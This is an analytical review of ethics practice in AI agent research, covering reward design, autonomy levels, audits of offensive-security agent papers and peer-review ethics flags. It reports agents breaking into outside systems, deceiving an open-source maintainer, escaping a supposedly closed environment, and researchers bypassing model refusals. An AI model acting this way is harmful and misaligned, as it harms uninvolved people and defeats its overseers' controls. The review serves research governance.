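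Publishing a defence helps developers, and this one worked well in tests, but it protects only the agents whose developers adopt it. The defence is a short standing instruction, so the makers of the main coding agents could probably have added it before publication if the researchers had warned them. No single fix exists, which is a good reason not to delay publication indefinitely but a weaker reason to give developers no notice.

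In about 8,500 trials, the harmful code could reach only fake passwords and send them only to an address on the same machine, so no outside system was involved.

### Permissions, monitoring and passing tests

Feng and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and safety evaluation for any real-world use of agents trained with RewardFlow. They also warn of harm when an agent's "success criteria are inappropriate", which could happen with their own method.

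RewardFlow combines several attempts at the same task into a map of situations. A situation $d$ steps from success has a value of $0.9^d$ (with the setting used in the paper's example), and the reward for each action is the change in value it causes. Suppose an agent is one step from finishing a purchase, a situation with a value of 0.9. Buying raises the value to 1, for a reward of 0.1. Asking the user to confirm the price first leads to a new situation that is still one step from success, so the agent gets no reward for asking.

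Both attempts end in a purchase and get the same outcome reward, but the extra reward for each action favours the agent that did not ask for confirmation. Permission controls could block the purchase until the user confirms it, but training would still have taught the agent to treat asking as a wasted step. The developer would have to correct that by counting only confirmed purchases as successes.

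In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the most direct warning about test scores. They trained four coding models with rewards for features such as correct syntax or passing tests. They write that none of these rewards guarantees that code is correct beyond the cases tested, and that developers should therefore not treat a better pass rate as a substitute for testing, review and security audits.

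Their results support the warning. Rewarding one model for answers that resembled reference solutions raised its score on a set of short programming problems from 65.2% to 68.9%, but lowered its score on a set of more recent problems from 13.4% to 7.1%. A developer who looked only at the first set would have concluded that the model had improved.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that better training could help people write malicious code and, unusually, state that they did not test for this. They also list energy use as a harm, because rewards based on running code nearly doubled training time for two of the models.

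### What the statements leave out about bias

Only the Darwin Gödel Machine paper discusses bias. Zhang and colleagues note that models may prefer certain programming languages and may be less useful to communities whose tools are rare in the training data. They tested the agent in several languages as a partial remedy and recommend that future studies look for biased failures.

The statement is fairly specific about one problem, that the agent may be more useful to some programmers than to others. It does not address whether the agent's code would treat people unfairly by race, gender or religion, which a test in C++ and Rust could not reveal.

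The other seven papers do not discuss bias, although two of them reprint NeurIPS guidance that lists unfair decisions as an example of a negative impact. The omission is understandable in a paper about repairing software bugs or solving puzzles, but harder to defend in one about general coding agents, because programmers also use these agents to write software that screens job applicants or determines who qualifies for a benefit.

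A useful statement would name a decision, the groups it could affect and a test. For example, authors could run a matched-pair audit by gender on 100 hiring programs the agent wrote. Authors who have not run such an audit could say so, as Ouyang and colleagues do for malicious code.

### People who never agreed to a test

AgencyBench's researchers explained the project to the 20 experts who wrote its tasks, protected their privacy and paid them well above the local minimum wage. Conferences have clear rules for such contributors, but much less clear ones for people an agent reaches by accident, such as the open-source maintainer AISI's agent tried to deceive during a test.

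An earlier case shows how ethics reviewers can overlook such people. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux project proposed changes with deliberate flaws to study whether its maintainers would notice. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers objected that nobody had asked them to take part in an experiment, and in 2021 a leading Linux developer blocked contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE symposium had accepted.

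Under the Menlo principles, the researchers owed duties to both the maintainers and Linux users, whether or not the maintainers counted as research subjects. The experiment used the maintainers' time without permission and could have exposed users to harm.

Asking for consent can ruin a study of whether people notice deception. US rules therefore allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would otherwise be impracticable and the waiver does not harm people's rights. Researchers should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. A study in which an agent breaks into a company's database is very unlikely to meet the minimal-risk condition.

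In the agent incidents of 2026, the testers had not planned to involve outsiders, so they had nobody to ask. Their duties were to prevent contact and, when that failed, to stop the agent, warn the people affected and repair the damage. These duties apply even when nobody can prove a loss, because someone who has received a malicious file needs to know.

Reviewers also need to consider the number of runs. Claude broke into outside systems in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a proposal for 100 runs would have a 0.4% chance of at least one break-in, which a board might accept. Over all 141,006 runs, the same rate gives an expected six. A board that approves small batches separately can therefore accept a large total risk without considering it.

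Simulated people can replace real ones in some tests. AgencyBench used a language model as the user who tells an agent what it got wrong. Human experts rated how closely its feedback on 50 sampled attempts matched their colleagues', and the average rating was 4.69 out of 5. But explaining which checklist items an agent missed is much easier than imitating a suspicious maintainer under pressure. When a study needs such a maintainer, researchers could hire programmers who agree in advance that some of the contributions they review over the next few months may be tests.

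### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

All of this advice assumes that the research should go ahead. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argue that some of it should not. Their scale of autonomy has five levels:

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of a letter |
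| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | The model sends a complaint to sales or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what settings | The model looks up an order by its number |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | The model looks up the order, then issues a refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own program to process refunds |

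Self-written code is at the top level of autonomy because at the lower levels a developer has decided in advance which operations are possible. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that the most serious are risks to safety, which can include loss of life. They give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They favour agents that are only partly autonomous and remain under human control.

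One objection is that the scale measures who chooses the next operation, not how much damage that operation can do. An agent that writes code in a sealed container is at the top level but can do little harm outside the container. An agent whose one fixed tool pays invoices is lower on the scale but could empty a company's bank account.

Mitchell and colleagues can answer that their concern is code that goes beyond limits people have set in advance, so the container matters. The disagreement is then about whether such limits hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. The incident supports the general worry about giving up control, but also shows that an agent's position on the scale is a poor guide to its danger unless the limits around it are reliable.

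Another objection is that human control may be only a formality, since people can tire of approval requests and stop checking them carefully, and a person is often slower than an automatic shutdown. This is a strong argument against relying on approval alone. But if people can't supervise an agent properly, a developer could also give it less access, which would reduce the risk without making it more autonomous.

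Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefits of research on self-improving agents outweigh its risks, partly because it develops methods for keeping such agents controlled and auditable. They also suggest that an agent could learn to improve its own safety as well as its coding, but they offer only a preliminary experiment on this, so the benefit is still mostly unproven. Researchers do need to study self-modifying agents to find out how they fail. But the case for this research is much stronger for experiments in a sandbox than for general release, and Zhang and colleagues discourage use outside one.

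Another argument for continuing this research is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will continue, and defenders may be left with weaker tools than attackers. This supports building strong defensive agents and testing them under tight control, but it doesn't show that giving them wide access is safe. Every developer can also use the same argument to justify going faster.

One option between banning self-modification and giving an agent full autonomy is to let it change only some parts of itself. SpecForge's agent can rewrite its notes but not its model's weights or the procedure that chooses the next revision. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own code but not the process that decides which versions it builds on. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding a part that could halt the rest and that the agent can't modify. This would help only if the agent couldn't bypass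 that part from outside, so the agent would still need a sandbox.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), treat autonomy as a design choice separate from a model's ability. They define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the agent, and at the highest, an observer who can only watch it or stop it in an emergency. A developer could therefore give the same model more freedom in one job than in another, for example by letting an accountant's agent sort receipts unsupervised but requiring the accountant to approve every payment.

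This seems a better basis for rules than whether an agent writes its own code. A ban on self-written code would stop many useful experiments in sealed environments, including safety tests, and would still allow the invoice agent to make payments nobody had checked. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is most convincing for agents that can run new code on live systems, where a mistake may be irreversible and may harm people who had no part in the decision to use the agent.

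## Whether ethics reporting changes research practice

Recommendations protect people only if researchers act on them. One recent study compares the dangers researchers acknowledge with the precautions they report, and another follows papers after reviewers raised ethical objections.

### An audit of agents built to attack

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited 54 papers about agents that break into computer systems on their own. Security testers use such agents to find weaknesses. The current version of the audit covers papers from 2023 to June 2026 that present a working attack agent as their main contribution and report tests of it. Happe and Cito found 35 of the 54 papers by screening 215 results from Scopus, a database of academic publications. They found the other 19 by screening 186 papers that cite two early studies in the field, because much of this research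 appears only as preprints, which Scopus covers poorly.

They scored each paper on eleven points:

- whether it discusses ethics
- who is affected and who benefits
- how harms and benefits compare
- whether the agent is dual use
- how better models would change its effects
- how the researchers protected the experiment
- whether an ethics board was involved
- whether the researchers reported new security flaws to the makers of the software
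- whether they told model providers about any refusals they had bypassed
- on what terms they released the agent
- what advice they gave defenders

All the points except the one about better models come from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored the papers and discussed hard cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

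| What the researchers reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment | 49 (91%) |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 (69%) |
| Dual-use risk | 31 (57%) |
| Public release of the source code | 21 (39%) |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 (31%) |
| Bypassing a model's refusals | 9 (17%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 |

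Happe and Cito's main finding is that 57% of papers recognise dual use, while 15% report a concrete measure against it. Four of the eight papers with such a measure restricted access to the agent for stated security reasons. The other four gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models, and one of them had also reported new flaws to the makers of the affected products. Happe and Cito didn't count general advice, such as removing unneeded software. Including it raises the share of papers with a countermeasure to a third.

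Even on the most generous assumptions, a smaller gap remains between recognising the risk of misuse and acting on it. If every team that said nothing about releasing its code was deliberately withholding it, and every team that protected its experiment had also recognised the risk, then 52 papers count as recognising it and 38 as acting on it. These assumptions are almost certainly too generous.

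Of the researchers who acknowledged dual use, 52% offered some countermeasure, even if only general defensive advice, compared with 9% of the rest. For concrete measures, the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing about misuse may prompt researchers to address it, but researchers who already care about misuse are also more likely to write about it.

### Protecting the laboratory and protecting the public

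Suppose a team builds an agent that breaks into office networks, and tests it on virtual machines with no internet connection. The isolation protects the team's university and everyone outside it during the experiment. The team then publishes the code, and a stranger deletes the line that limits the agent to the test network and uses it to attack a hospital. The isolation doesn't protect the hospital, because it came from the laboratory's test setup, which the stranger doesn't use.

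Researchers could help the hospital by giving the code only to people with a legitimate use for it, describing how to recognise the agent's activity on a network, and telling the model's provider how the agent got past its refusals. These measures are much rarer in the audited papers than isolation. One likely reason is that researchers already need isolation to stop the agent from damaging their laboratory and ruining the experiment.

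The two kinds of protection overlap. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face during a test, and better isolation would have prevented it. Four of the audited teams sent their agents to a dedicated test system over the public internet, where a mistake could have affected someone else. Happe and Cito count these teams' papers among nine that might have needed an ethics review but reported none.

### How far the audit applies

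Offensive security is unusual within agent research because its agents are meant to break into computers. An agent that books travel creates different risks and needs different precautions, so the 15% figure can't be generalized to agent papers as a whole.

Security researchers who work with human subjects seem to discuss ethics more than their colleagues do. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found some discussion of ethics in 315, or 27%. Many of the papers without any were theoretical or proposed better defences. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics.

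*The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review from another field, found a much smaller gap between mentioning ethics and taking precautions. It covers 176 papers that use language models to interpret human behaviour. Of these, 97 mentioned ethics, and 75 of those reported at least one precaution the researchers had taken. The comparison is loose because the two audits count different things. If Happe and Cito had accepted any precaution, including isolation, nearly all the papers they audited would have passed.

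An audit of papers also can't detect precautions that nobody wrote down, such as a private warning to a model's provider. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers and concluded that published ethics sections leave out much of the reasoning behind them. Happe and Cito therefore describe what is missing as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct. They included five papers from their own group, one of which is among the field's two founding studies. Both founding studies suppressed a model's refusals.

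Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so they cannot show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist, because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing harms without preventing any.

### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what happens after a reviewer raises an ethics concern. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, and the conference publishes reviews even for papers it rejects. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had a flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a publication index, read the likely matches, and found later public versions of 446 of the rejected or withdrawn papers.

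They then compared the two versions of each paper on the point that the reviewer had raised:

| Change related to the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly in the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

Changes in the last group included removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent, restricting access to data and adding safety tests. The researchers conclude that flags mostly change how authors present their work.

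The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study doesn't establish how many flags were justified. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 papers have a real ethical problem, and that reviewers flag 40% of those and 4% of the rest. They would raise about 47 flags, close to ICLR's actual rate, and only eight would be justified. If those eight teams all changed their research and nobody else did, every justified flag would have worked, but only 17% of flagged papers would have changed, the same share that Nishi and colleagues found.

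Those numbers are invented, but some flags clearly concern missing information more than bad practice. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes, and in six the relevant practice was already in place. Such papers may need only a clearer description.

The study also lacks a comparison with unflagged papers. Researchers often revise their methods between submissions, so some of the 76 changes might have happened anyway. Knowing how often authors change their methods after ordinary technical criticism would help in judging whether 17% is low.

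Abandoned projects could shift the result in the other direction. The team found no later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. The true rate of change could range from 4%, if flags led none of these papers' authors to give up or change course, to 80%, if flags led all of them to do so, though both extremes are implausible. Many authors had also had little time to publish again, since 1,100 of the flags came from the 2026 conference. The study leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, although reviewers have the most influence over authors still hoping for acceptance.

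### What three interviews can add

In the review histories, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the later version. This may be one reason why objections have little lasting effect. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might never mention it.

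Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to discuss their decisions, and three agreed. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers" and made only small additions before resubmitting. Another compared it to a coin flip and rewrote the introduction and abstract, but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third saw review as an editorial process, cut the part reviewers had criticised, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling.

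These accounts show how authors can revise a paper without reconsidering the research, but they can't show how common that attitude is. Even if half of all flagged authors let reviews guide their research, three chosen at random would all say otherwise one time in eight. The three also volunteered, and people frustrated by a rejection may have been more willing to talk. The third researcher's new data labelling shows that a change made for presentation can still involve substantial new work.

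### What happens when a statement is compulsory

No published audit appears to have measured whether agent papers comply with the 2026 rules. Experience at other conferences suggests that requiring statements reliably gets researchers to write them, but not necessarily with much thought.

Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, compared two music conferences. Ethics statements were optional at the first, where 37 of 133 papers included one, and compulsory at the second, where 49 of the 50 papers on AI included one. Many of the compulsory statements were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines and covered little beyond funding and recruitment. The conferences attract different kinds of work, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

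Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. More than half said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025, when it first required the section, than for any other conference. But two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. USENIX Security rejected more than 20% of first-round submissions in 2025, mainly because the section was missing.

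USENIX has since withdrawn the requirement. Its 2027 call for papers strongly encourages an ethics appendix, and reviewers will still assess ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds. Researchers could use the change to run a better study, comparing the precautions reported in papers from 2026 and 2027 and asking a sample of authors from both years about precautions they took but didn't report.

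### Reviewing research earlier

Because conference review comes after the experiments, Nishi and colleagues propose that authors submit a short ethics plan before the full paper. For an offensive agent, a reviewer could then ask whether the test network is really closed while closing it still takes only an afternoon.

The main difficulty with early review is the time it takes. At half an hour per submission, early review of everything in Nishi and colleagues' collection would have taken about 24,000 hours, compared with about 1,250 for the flagged submissions alone. Security conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers. Several senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that early advice from ethics committees wasn't feasible, and two recalled that a voluntary advice service had closed because few people used it. The people who most need advice may not realise they have an ethical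 problem.

It would take less work if conferences asked for an early plan only when an agent will have internet access, act on real accounts or attack software that other people use. Researchers could identify most of these projects by answering a few factual questions, which would require no training in ethics. To test whether this works, a conference could offer early advice to a random half of these projects and compare the precautions researchers take in each half.

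### Flags that follow a paper

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess this disclosure without showing the earlier reviews to the people judging the paper. This would directly address cases where authors make concessions and then drop them after a rejection.

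It would also preserve mistaken flags. In the example with 47 flags, 39 of the flagged teams would have to answer a mistaken objection each time they submitted the paper. Committees can also disagree about a real problem. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees knew of a paper that one leading security conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. A fair system would let the independent reviewer cancel a flag permanently. It would also need a way to catch authors who don't disclose a flag, because most conferences don't publish the reviews of rejected papers.

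With those two additions, the proposal seems worth trying. It uses reviewers' time on the small share of papers where someone has already seen a problem.

### Asking for actions instead of descriptions

Happe and Cito propose a checklist for offensive agents. Under it, researchers would describe concrete ways to misuse the agent, explain how better models would change the danger, and state which harms they had not addressed. They would also consult an ethics board whenever the agent could reach the public internet, report bypassed refusals to the model's provider, and tell defenders how to protect themselves.

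A checklist like this is harder to satisfy with stock text such as "We acknowledge that this work could be misused," which answers a question about risks but not "Which provider did you notify, and when?" Specific questions also help reviewers, who can check a date more easily than they can judge someone's moral reasoning.

Any fixed list will miss dangers its designers didn't foresee, and questions about hacking agents would be useless for an agent that screens job applicants. Barnett and colleagues argue that a long checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees rated the idea of guidance for particular research methods 4.6 out of 5 on average, but the interviewers had told them to ignore practical limits. One interviewee admitted they wouldn't read such material before writing an ethics section.

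### Whether to release offensive prototypes

Security researchers have argued for decades about publishing attacks. Full disclosure pressures companies to fix their products, while coordinated disclosure gives a company time to repair a flaw before the public learns of it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, explain why neither practice suits agents well. An exploit for one flaw in one product becomes mostly harmless once users install the repair. But an agent looks for whatever flaws a target has, so researchers can't warn a single company and wait for its repair before publishing.

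An agent can also become more dangerous after release, because anyone can connect the same harness to a better model. Cochise, an agent that Happe and Cito released openly, became 16 to 25 times as successful with newer models. Researchers often justify a release by pointing out that their prototype is too weak for real attacks, but that may be true for only a few months. Only two of the 54 audited papers mentioned that better models would make their agent easier to misuse.

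The main argument for open release is that it helps defenders who can't afford professional testers. A small charity could use a free agent to find the holes in its own website, and independent researchers can check whether a published agent works as described. Restricted access also lets whoever controls it exclude people, and a small charity is less likely than a bank to pass vetting. During the July attack, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face, but a downloadable one was available.

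Restricted tools can still help defenders a great deal. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credits much of this to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not opened to the public. But finding more flaws only helps a project that has people to fix them. Mozilla is a well-known organisation with engineers who can act on what a model finds. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used networking tool, first received a flood of worthless AI-written reports and later spent hours a day on good ones.

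Withholding code also gives limited protection when others can easily rebuild it. Only one of the 54 audited papers reported new vulnerabilities. Most of the agents automated known techniques, so a skilled attacker could probably build something similar from the written description. Withholding works better against unskilled attackers, who also gain the most ability from a finished agent.

Among the 27 papers that released code or offensive prompts, 41% included some countermeasure, compared with 26% of the 27 that released neither, so releasing these materials doesn't indicate carelessness.

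Staged release is a compromise in which researchers publish their findings first, give the agent to reviewers and selected defenders, and make more of it public later. Delaying publication of an ordinary software flaw gives the maker time to fix it, but delaying an agent's release is useful mainly if the researchers tell the model's provider how the agent works, so that the provider can learn to detect it. This doesn't help with agents that run on downloaded models. Vetting people for early access also takes staff that a university group may not have, so a conference or a national security agency would be better placed to do it.

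Conference rules can discourage researchers from withholding code for safety reasons. For 2026, USENIX warned that it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld code or data without a satisfactory reason, though it allowed exceptions for ethical concerns such as unpatched flaws. The 2027 rules add "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason, which plausibly covers an attack agent. Researchers who use this exception could still publish the test results, the defensive advice and the parts of the harness unrelated to attacks, and give reviewers the rest in confidence.
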